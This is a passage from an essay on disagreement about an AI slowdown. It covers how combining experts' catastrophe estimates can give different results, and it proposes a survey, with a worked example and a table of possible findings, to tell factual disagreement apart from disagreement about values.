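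Combining experts' judgments also becomes harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance, their combined evidence for a catastrophe is 0.32. If they count as evidence against a catastrophe, the result is 0.042 or 0.03, depending on the rule for handling conflicting evidence. Lohn acknowledges that such variation is an important shortcoming.

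### A study that could identify the split

To find out why people disagree about a slowdown, researchers could describe one slowdown to everyone, including its cost and any medical advances it would delay. Otherwise, people who expect different costs will look as if they have different values. Each participant would then answer four sets of questions:

- *Near-term forecasts.* She forecasts AI developments over the next year or two, and the researchers pay her by a proper scoring rule.
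- *Effectiveness.* She gives the probability of catastrophe by 2100 without the slowdown and with it.
- *Choices with stipulated probabilities.* The researchers tell her to assume that the slowdown would remove all the risk, and that the risk is 10%, then 3%, then 1%, and so on. The figure at which she stops supporting it is her action threshold. They also ask what figures she really had in mind.
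- *The actual choice.* She says whether she would support the slowdown given her own forecasts.

Suppose that Novak and Amari answer like this.

| | Novak | Amari |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the slowdown | 20% | 0.12% |
| Probability with it | 15% | 0.06% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 5 | 0.06 |
| Action threshold | 2% | 0.5% |
| Predicted choice | Supports | Opposes |

Amari would support the slowdown with Novak's forecasts, and Novak would oppose it with Amari's. Swapping their thresholds instead would change neither decision. Their disagreement is therefore about the facts, even though Amari counts a catastrophe about four times as heavily as Novak does. Their estimates of the slowdown's effectiveness don't explain the disagreement, because Amari opposes the slowdown despite expecting it to remove half of the risk, while Novak expects it to remove only a quarter.

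With many participants, the researchers could look for several patterns.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Similar thresholds, different probabilities without the slowdown | People disagree about the danger, and evidence about AI could bring them together. |
| Similar probabilities without the slowdown, different probabilities with it | They disagree about whether it would work, so a better design might win support. |
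| Similar reductions, different thresholds | They disagree about what matters. Better forecasts won't help, but a cheaper slowdown might. |
| Actual choices often differ from predicted ones | People care about something the questions left out, such as consent, or they answered carelessly. |
| One side does better on near-term forecasts | There is some reason to trust its other forecasts more, but not its values. |

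None of these answers would reveal whether someone's wishes had shaped her forecasts. The researchers could partly test for this by randomly assigning half of the participants to make the actual choice first and the other half to give their forecasts first. If people gave higher probabilities after declaring support for the slowdown, or lower ones after opposing it, taking a side would have changed their forecasts. Finding no difference would be less informative, because people who took a side years ago would give the same forecasts in either order.
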